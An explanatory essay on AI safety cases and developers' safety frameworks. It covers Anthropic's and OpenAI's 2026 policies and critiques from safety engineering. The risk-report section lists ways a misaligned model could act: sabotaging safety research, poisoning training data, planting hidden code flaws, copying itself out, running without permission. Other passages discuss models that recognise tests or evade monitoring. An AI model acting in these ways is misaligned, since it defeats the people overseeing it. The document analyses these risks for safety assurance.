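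They also treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that future cases could assign each claim a probability and carry these probabilities through the whole argument. They decline to put a number on the acceptable level of risk because they think it would suggest more precision than current methods have. Percentages for A and J call for the same caution, since a reviewer can calculate how doubts combine but not how large each doubt should be.

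The template has become less useful for the most capable models since 2024. OpenAI places Sol, Luna and Astra above its cybersecurity thresholds, so it could hardly argue that they are unable to help with serious cyberattacks. A case for them would have to show that the safeguards are sufficient, which requires a different argument from the one Goemans and colleagues wrote. A developer could still break claims down in the same way, for instance by separating the claim that its monitor detects attacks from the claim that staff respond in time.

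### What a safety case can do for a framework

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases can document adherence to a framework, allow the framework to be more flexible, and make it better justified.

The simplest use of a safety case is to document adherence by recording how a particular system meets the framework's conditions. Buhl and colleagues mainly describe this use in their post for the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer might write a case to make sure that an upcoming system meets the developer's commitments, then send it to outsiders who try to find mistakes. If the case claims only that the system meets those commitments, it establishes A alone.

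Safety cases can also make a framework more flexible. The right safeguards are difficult to specify for a future model that nobody understands yet, and a very specific promise may commit a developer to the wrong ones. The developer can instead promise an outcome, such as safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and use a safety case to show that it has achieved that outcome.

Because of this flexibility, the wording of a framework determines whether A or J is harder to show. If the only rule is that the company will release a model only if the risk is acceptable, J is trivially true, but showing A requires a complete argument about the risk. If the framework instead consists entirely of 40 named tests with a passing score for each, anyone with access to the results can verify A quickly, but showing J requires almost the whole argument. Real frameworks mix the two kinds of rule.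 OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard, for example, formally belongs to A, but showing that it has been met requires the kind of reasoning needed for J. A company can reword its framework to move parts of the argument from one premise to the other, but it still has to make the whole argument.

Finally, writing a safety case makes a developer state assumptions that its framework leaves implicit. The most important is usually that a system below the thresholds poses acceptable risk. Staff who run the tests every few months may never ask why that should be true, but someone writing the full argument will notice that a step is missing. Buhl and colleagues also want the case to state how confident the developer is in each claim, which would make it harder to present a guess as established.

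### Whether to argue J once, in the framework

A developer could object that J is a claim about the framework and therefore belongs in the framework itself. A company that releases ten models a year should not have to defend the same thresholds ten times. It would also be better to argue for J when no launch is pending, for the same reason that it is better to set thresholds early.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, provide support for much of this. Their rubric lets outsiders grade a framework on seven criteria, using 21 more specific indicators. The criteria fall into three groups:

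| Group | What graders assess | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Whether the company is likely to follow it | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of staff |
| Assurance | Whether outsiders can verify both | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Effectiveness is close to J. To grade credibility, outsiders look for a clear explanation of how the threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards lead to acceptable risk. They also consider whether empirical evidence supports the explanation and whether experts find it convincing. Alaga and colleagues give expert agreement less weight than empirical evidence because experts may be biased. They also do not treat common practice as proof, since the best available practices might still leave the risk too high. To grade robustness,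 outsiders consider safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision.

Alaga and colleagues want the framework to contain or link to the reasons for its main choices, including why its safeguards are adequate for a given level of ability. They also want independent experts to review the framework's effectiveness when the company drafts or updates it, and outside auditors to check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether the company has implemented it. The expert review bears on premise J, and the audits bear on premise A.

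Buhl and colleagues agree that a good framework should contain its own justification, and describe safety cases as a helpful prompt for supplying it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to put J. A framework is a natural place to defend the list of risks and the level of the thresholds, because these depend largely on what attackers could do and how much harm would follow. The other claims depend more on the particular system. Tests that would have caught every dangerous ability in last year's model may miss one in this year's, and a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on the next. The people writing a framework also could not know that the company would later release a model's weights.

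The sensible compromise is a reusable argument that the developer rechecks for each system. Alaga and colleagues suggest that frameworks should ideally state the conditions under which they are valid. For example, a company could publish a full defence of its cyber thresholds that holds for models that are available only through its API, that customers cannot train further, and that the company has tested in the past three months. In the safety case for a new model, the company could cite this defence and show that the model meets the conditions. If it decided to release the weights, the model would no longer meet them and the company would need a new argument. The AI Security Institute is developing templates that work similarly. They are rough arguments that a developer fills in for a particular system.

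A drawback of reuse is that one mistake in a justification shared by ten models makes all ten safety cases fail. Ten separate arguments might repeat the mistake, but their writers and reviewers would have more chances to notice it. A company that intends to reuse an argument should therefore expect reviewers to examine it more closely than a case for a single release.

Most published frameworks do not yet contain a justification that a safety case could reuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion, which is very close to J, is whether the developer shows that its combinations of thresholds and safeguards keep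 the remaining risk below the level it accepts.

Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion with 50%, partly because it connected its security levels to threat models. OpenAI and Meta each scored 25%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that justified the level of its thresholds in advance. They also found almost no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such a target, a reviewer has little basis for deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

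The frameworks did no better at showing that they cover all relevant risks. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left particular risks out. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously because research on the likelihood of these abilities was methodologically immature. That may explain why Cohere had no good test for them, but it would not help in a safety case, because immature research cannot show that a risk is small.

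Clauses that let a company take its competitors' safeguards into account raise a further difficulty. Stelling and colleagues found them in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic's stated that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. A company that used this clause would still be following its framework, but J would rest on the claim that a small addition to an already high risk is acceptable. The company would have to defend that claim openly.

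Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contained certain commitments, not how good those commitments were. They left out other documents, so a company may have defended its thresholds internally or in a report on a particular model. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. A low score therefore shows only that a developer could not simply cite the published text in support of J and would have to supply most of the justification in the safety case itself. It does not show that following the framework leads to unacceptable risk.

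## The view that the case should argue from the risk itself

In a case built on a framework, most of the effort goes into justifying J, the claim that any system meeting the framework's conditions poses acceptable risk. On a more demanding view, the developer should drop this general claim and argue about the specific system. The developer lists the harms the system could cause, works out how each could happen, shows what it has done to prevent them, and states how much risk remains. A test score below a capability threshold can still be evidence about one route to harm, but the conclusion no longer depends on the framework having set the threshold correctly.

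The difference is clearest for harms that have no threshold. Suppose a framework has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new model scores below both. The company then lets the model edit the code that will train its successor. An adherence check would find nothing wrong, but a case that starts from possible harms would still have to explain why the model will not tamper with that code.

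### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues approach AI from safety engineering. They reviewed work on safety cases by AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and several research groups. None of this work had gone through formal peer review. AI researchers usually justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in other industries, which began formally with the British nuclear industry in 1965. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI researchers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name.

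Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Many argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. The equivalent evidence for an AI model would include what the developer removed from the training data, whether managers considered the risks of a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and what the developer does after release.

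For the same reason, Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal from the AI Security Institute to write a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining (the initial stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text). Decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, so a reviewer who sees one stage at a time may miss the connection. They also object to the suggestion that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. If nobody understands a very capable model well, it arguably matters more whether the people around it report problems and act on them.

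Some of their other criticisms are about how safety cases are written. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks is followed directly by evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. A proposal in another AI paper to turn good arguments into hard standards would remove the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide.

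Feakins and colleagues reason by analogy and do not show that AI developers who followed these methods would have fewer accidents. They also concede that some quantitative techniques from safety engineering will probably not work on AI systems, which are so unpredictable. But their complaint about timing is persuasive even without the analogy, because several of the harms that worry AI researchers could occur inside the company before anyone decides on a release.

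### From hazards to an argument

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and hazardous events, which can cause harm and are close to what AI developers call threat models. They try to eliminate each hazard. Where they can't, they reduce the risk by making the hazardous event less likely or its consequences less severe, and they record what they did. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

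Feakins and colleagues apply this to a model that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model picks up relevant knowledge from pretraining data that is too large for the developer to filter completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some jailbreaks still succeed, so the developer then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, a side effect the risk owner may decide to accept.

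British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the developer keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with AI, where even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. It is not clear that it would. If the harm really is infinite, no effort to reduce it is disproportionate, and the developer could never deploy anything. If the harm is finite but enormous, someone still has to estimate its size, and a company that judges for itself what is proportionate has an interest in the answer.

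Thresholds play a limited role in this approach. Feakins and colleagues compare them to safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safety measure has to reduce a risk. Engineers first assess the risk, then derive the required level from the assessment, usually with the help of an industry standard such as ISO 26262 for cars. AI companies' levels are not based on any such standard. Feakins and colleagues would welcome such standards for individual hazards, so they don't object to levels themselves, but they want the level to follow from the risk assessment.

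They illustrate the approach with a case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which broad goals branch into narrower ones. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, the developer argues that it has controls in place during development, during deployment and afterwards. Each branch ends with a reference to data or results as evidence, and the notation lets the developer attach a statement of confidence to a claim.

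Unlike the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, this case can still be made after a model gets a high test score, because the ability is only the first step towards possible harm. The developer still has to show what happens at the remaining steps. It would suit models like Astra, which has already crossed its developer's thresholds.

It is only an illustration, though. It covers two of many possible hazardous events and takes its evidence from published research, not from one system that a company wants to release. The approach is also far from measuring risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is good evidence that the training has an effect, but neither figure is the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A developer that wants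 to call the remaining risk acceptable has to estimate that probability from such figures.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has moved part of the way towards this view. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to centre on AI Safety Levels, which tied particular safeguards to particular levels of ability. Version 3, from February 2026, largely replaced the levels with a requirement for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the changes in detail and criticises many of them.

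Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering threat models, evidence, safeguards and an overall judgement of risk. The reports are supposed to be candid even about risks that Anthropic's models barely increase because competitors' models pose them too. When Anthropic releases a new model between reports, it explains what has changed since the last report. It does the same within 30 days of realising that an internal model makes an update necessary. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned safety measures, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than commitments.

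Anthropic still applies the protections of its third safety level and, for known biological and chemical weapons, aims for a strong argument that its models do not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It has dropped other requirements, including the dedicated checks for cyberattacks and for radiological and nuclear weapons, and the rule that triggered new assessments at set increases in training scale. It also withdrew its promise not to release models that might be unsafe.

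Having fewer fixed categories does not necessarily improve coverage. A risk-based case is supposed to begin with a wide search for hazards, and a company that drops a category should be able to explain why that search no longer identifies it as a hazard. Mowshowitz finds the removal of cyberattacks odd because OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core area.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It still uses thresholds, and it explains that Anthropic updated two of them, for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But the part on misalignment is entirely an argument about risk.

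The threat is that a model with extensive access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic describes eight pathways. A model could put too little effort into safety research or sabotage it. It could plant hidden flaws in code, or poison the training data, to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

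Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight numbered claims about these dangers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), explains how they fit together. Anthropic divides the total expected harm into three parts:

*total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment.*

The first term covers misalignment that arises by accident in training, and Anthropic splits it again by type. Known misalignment is the kind that staff have already seen. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour in most situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. For each type, the expected harm is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would lead to, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Claims 2 to 6 supply most of the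 values:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would lead to | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

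The table shows that the argument is most vulnerable on pervasive misalignment. Anthropic does not claim that the harm from it would be limited, and is only somewhat confident that it would stop that harm. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

Four pieces of evidence support Claim 3. Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to be pervasively misaligned. Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in obvious ways. The current models' training is somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations, did not find it. Anthropic judges that two of these make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way can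 be valid. If each piece of evidence is three times as likely for a model without pervasive misalignment, and the four are independent, together they divide the odds of misalignment by 81. But they may reduce the odds very little if they share a false assumption.

The other claims depend, at least in part, on Claim 1, which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test them. For example, a clean record for earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden their misbehaviour. The LessWrong post finds the same dependence in many of the later claims. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if Claim 1 is true and 5% if it is false. A reader who is 95% sure of Claim 1 should then put the overall chance at about 0.35%, with nearly three quarters of that coming from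 the possibility that Claim 1 is false. That reader would learn more from better evidence for Claim 1 than from further support for the other claims.

Adding supports can strengthen Claim 3, but part of Claim 5 is a chain of steps that must all hold, so each added step weakens it. A model that tries to cause harm would probably try many times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, staff would notice at least one, and they would then stop the harm. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 66% chance.

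Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. It covers the second term in the sum, harm through pathways that Anthropic has not listed. Without it, the other claims could all be true and the total risk could still be high, because they cover only the eight listed pathways. An adherence check would not include this claim, because Anthropic could follow its policy fully and still overlook a ninth pathway.

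The support for Claim 7 is thin. The LessWrong post summarizes it as Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways, and calls this unsatisfying. The post is almost as critical of Claim 8, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which depends on how hard it would be to hide such an attack and on how few people would want to attempt it. Goemans and colleagues also had difficulty showing that the list of dangers in their cyber template was complete, and it may be impossible to prove this for any list. A company could at least test its list against events. Whenever an AI model misbehaves at any company, staff could check whether one of the eight pathways describes what happened, and each incident that fits none of them would count against Claim 7.

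Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, up from very low in February. Arguing from risk has the advantage of showing this change, since a finding of adherence could have been the same both times. It also lets outsiders identify which step of the argument they reject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But "low" is a verbal rating that Anthropic chose itself, whereas Buhl and colleagues' sketch compared the risk with a numerical limit.

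### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has introduced arguments about risk earlier, before and during training. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 call for structured safety documentation before the company starts or continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

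The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) gives examples of each. Staff should repair training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this exceeds a set limit. They should use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run), and fix any gaps they find. A monitoring system should alert someone on call to misbehaviour and pause the run automatically if necessary.

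The guidelines also set out who has to be convinced. As 卜 reports, a team member who did not write the safety case looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

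Most of this is a list of practices. To turn one of them into an argument, a developer would have to connect it to a claim about risk. For the attacks on the sandbox, the claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet during the run. If last week's version failed to escape, the developer needs a reason to think next week's more capable version will fail too. It also needs to explain how hard the attackers tried and what would happen if the model got out anyway. A team could carry out every practice on the list without answering these questions, and would then have shown only adherence to the guidelines. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify the practices, but the same problem of justifying J could arise with the new document.

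The dissent report is the part most likely to prevent this, because its author has to look for the missing steps and a veto gives the objections some force. The outside assessments that OpenAI has commissioned to complement its safety cases may also help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are about the models, and evidence could prove any of them wrong, so they would be a better basis for a safety case than the list of practices.

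The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues warn against this kind of division between stages. In November, OpenAI described a process that covers more of a model's life. A model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to release, with a safety review before each move. The reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more once the model has broader access.

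This comes closer to what safety engineers do, because the argument changes with the operational context and continues from one stage to the next. It also keeps a gate at each stage. However, "sufficient" has no numerical threshold, much like "sufficiently minimize" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also says only that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions.

### Whether the developer is still bound

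The main objection to arguing from risk, which Mowshowitz raised against version 3 of Anthropic's policy, is that it frees a company from its promises. He argues that if a company only has to convince itself with its safety case, it can always do so when the release matters enough. To outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was to bind Anthropic. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a strong argument but also decides which arguments are strong. Mowshowitz finds no mechanism in the policy that would block a release.

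Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them. It therefore commits to holding back only when it is in the lead, and otherwise plans to match strong safeguards that its competitors adopt. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper for Carnegie made the case for firm conditions, defended the new version. He said the policy still serves its original goals of pushing the company to reduce risks, trying out safety practices, and building agreement about what the risks are.

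Mowshowitz thinks it no longer applies that pressure. He accepts that nobody knows yet where all the red lines should be, but considers it a bad sign if a company cannot name any. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August edition, however, he writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it could have kept to itself. Together with the higher risk rating, this suggests that a company free to write its own argument does not always use that freedom to make itself look good. It is weaker evidence that a company will hold back, because a company can be honest that a risk has grown and still release the next model.

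Anthropic's competitive argument is a reason not to promise to pause unilaterally, but it is not a reason to prefer arguments to thresholds. The two changes just happened to appear in the same document. A developer could promise in advance not to deploy above a stated level of risk and still choose how to show that the risk is below that level. Older industries work roughly like this. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers all have a say in how much residual risk to tolerate, and that established regulations and standards give the developer requirements to meet. AI companies have adopted the freedom to choose their own argument without most of the outside pressure that developers in those industries face.

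OpenAI's latest proposal would combine thresholds with safety arguments across the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they build anything more powerful. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One benchmark for it would be perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A threshold of this kind fixes when a developer has to make its case, not what counts as safe, and a company under pressure to launch could not move it alone. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common rules. The same problem led Anthropic to loosen its promise. Agreement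 among the main developers would remove much of that excuse, but so far only OpenAI has made the proposal, and somebody would still have to judge whether each demonstration was good enough.

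## The view that the added argument gives false confidence

Sceptics of safety cases doubt that anyone can judge them reliably. In their view, a well-written argument tends to convince its authors and reviewers whether or not the system is safe. Adding such an argument to a safety framework could therefore raise confidence without reducing the risk. The objection comes from safety engineering and is older than any AI safety framework.

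### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. She studied them and opposed making them the basis of US regulation. She explained this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and later in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

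Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will mostly look for reasons why it is. She adds that reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible.

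An invented example shows how this produces false confidence. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and every safe model gets a favourable safety case. If the authors look equally hard for evidence on both sides, they might catch 8 of the 10, which leaves 2 dangerous models among 92 favourable cases, or about 2%. If they mostly look for reassurance, they might catch only 2, and about 8% of the favourable cases would be wrong. Even these cases are slightly informative, since the risk was 10% without them. The harm comes when a reader assumes the search was balanced and believes the risk is 2%. *Probative Blindness* uses its title as the name for safety work that raises confidence more than it improves knowledge of real problems.

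Leveson also doubts that regulators could evaluate the arguments. A developer may choose any kind of argument, and no regulator can be expert in all of them. She describes a European regulator who accepted probabilistic arguments because the systems were too complex to understand. When she asked how he could know that the results were even reasonable, he had no answer. Staffing is also a problem. Norway had about 100 qualified staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

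The staffing objection is weaker for AI. If twelve developers each released ten models a year, Norway's ratio would require fewer than 120 reviewers. The expertise objection is stronger, because an aircraft's designers can explain how its parts work, but AI developers cannot yet do this for their models.

In *Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues (2011) asked whether there is a case against safety cases for software. They favoured detailed standards for each domain and stronger inspection, of the kind civil engineers use. In the slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) accepted that software fails in its own way but questioned whether this justifies regulators in departing from the methods of classical engineering. They also argued that a company's development process should be irrelevant to certifying its product, and that certifiers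 check the process because they can. This argument counts against adherence at least as much as against safety cases, since following a framework is largely a matter of process.

### The Nimrod safety case

The sceptics' best-known example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a part of the fuselage with no fire-suppression system. About a year and a half earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

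The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its message was that the aircraft was safe. The review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, traces how the fatal hazard got through:

1. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was among them.
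2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not disclose how many hazards remained.
3. The ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
4. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

Most of those involved, across three organisations, showed confirmation bias. They assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

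Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists twelve common faults in military safety cases. Several could easily recur in AI:

| Fault in military safety cases | What it might look like for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Auditors check the process, not the substance | A reviewer confirms that staff ran every test but never asks whether the tests could have found the danger |
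| Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | The case has 50 pages on offensive answers and one paragraph on sabotage |
| The people who operate the equipment have no say | A policy team writes the case without the engineers who handle the model's misbehaviour |
| The case describes the aircraft as designed and ignores its age | The case describes the model as tested and ignores the tools that customers have since connected to it |
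| The finished document sits on a shelf | Nobody updates the case after users find a new jailbreak |

The fault in the first row has a longer history. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The auditors had been checking adherence to the safety case, much as they might check adherence to a framework.

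Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when used properly. He recommended shorter documents, a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and the new name "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also adopted advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. The top goal in the diagram by Feakins and colleagues is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. That wording is problematic by this standard, though the hazards beneath it partly make up for it.

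Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write the cases, not the manufacturer. An AI developer usually both makes and operates its models. Its staff have the operating knowledge that BAE Systems lacked, but they also have the manufacturer's interest in a favourable answer.

The Nimrod accident is less clear evidence against safety cases in general than it first appears. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Some of the failures were also plain breaches of rules, because the project team did not follow its own safety management plan and QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations. A checklist would probably work no better if people signed reports without reading them.

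### Whether safety cases work

Leveson points out that advocates of safety cases have produced little evidence that they reduce accidents, while industries with excellent records, such as civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, rely on prescriptive rules. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore regime and later designed Australia's, disputes parts of this. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases has no source. He also considers the submarine comparison weak, because one organisation runs a few classes of similar submarines, which makes detailed rules feasible, whereas oil platforms differ greatly in design and belong to many companies.

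Neither side can settle the matter with accident statistics. The British offshore figures that Wilkinson cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime began, so they cannot be used to compare accidents before and after it. Leveson warns against attributing differences in national accident rates to the style of regulation, and her comparison between industries has the same problem.

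Other evidence consists mainly of opinions. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that the British regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. In healthcare, Liberati and colleagues (2023) concluded that safety cases may have some potential but may need to be modified, particularly for regulatory use.

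*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes the main study of the effectiveness of assurance cases, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published through NASA in 2017. They extracted seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. But the study relied on existing literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews with practitioners. People who have spent years writing safety cases may sincerely overrate them, which is the bias Leveson describes.

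Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. This admission carries some weight because Habli is one of the engineers urging AI developers to adopt safety-case methods in full. They do not infer that safety cases fail. Few safety methods have strong evidence behind them, because disasters are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare two kinds of assurance.

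They do sketch a study that would compare a structured safety case, a log of hazards and the records that DO-178C requires by counting the safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make almost no difference for an aircraft's wheel brakes but reduce incidents for a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, explicit arguments would help most where the technology is new. That possibility gives AI developers a reason to try safety cases, but not yet to trust them, because nobody has tested it.

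### Doubts specific to AI

Unlike aircraft manufacturers, AI developers still have no agreed method for arguing that a very capable model is safe. The McDermid Square, a rule of thumb in a British defence standard, calls for more extensive argument, more evidence and greater independence as the problem and the solution become less familiar. The most advanced AI is unfamiliar on both counts, so it should have to meet the highest standard of proof, even though engineers can prove the least about it.

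The evidence may also be misleading in a way that a careful author cannot easily correct. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, unlike a fuel pipe, which leaks or holds regardless of who inspects it. Suppose a dangerous model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in those. If it passes all 1,000 tests, only 100 of the results come from tests that could have revealed the danger. An author who accurately reports 1,000 clean results would still mislead the reader.

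The third difficulty is time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. The Nimrod team had nearly four years to produce a safety case for an aircraft that had been flying for decades, whereas Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months. A company that runs out of time can delay the model, release it with an argument it admits is weak, or release it with a weak argument it presents as strong. Only the last creates false confidence. An incomplete safety case can still be useful if it shows managers and outsiders how much remains unknown, though it would not justify the release by itself.

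### Better review or plain rules

The usual answer to confirmation bias is to have different people write and review the case. Wilkinson says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator, a role he thinks Leveson neglects. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, who made no difference. Reviewers need the time to read the case, enough access to check it, and the power to stop a release. They also need a different task from the author's. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument is likely to look for evidence where the developer looked, so reviewers are more likely to notice a missing hazard if they write down how the model could cause a disaster before reading the case. The defeaters in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues and OpenAI's dissent reports are both steps toward this kind of review.

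In the numerical example, a reviewer who catches half of the 8 dangerous models that the biased authors missed would cut the share of wrong favourable cases from about 8% to about 4%. If the reviewer overlooks the same things as the authors, the share stays at 8%. So the value of a review depends on how many flaws reviewers find, which researchers could measure. A contributor to Leveson's thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, proposed experiments to test which errors reviewers miss and whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find them.

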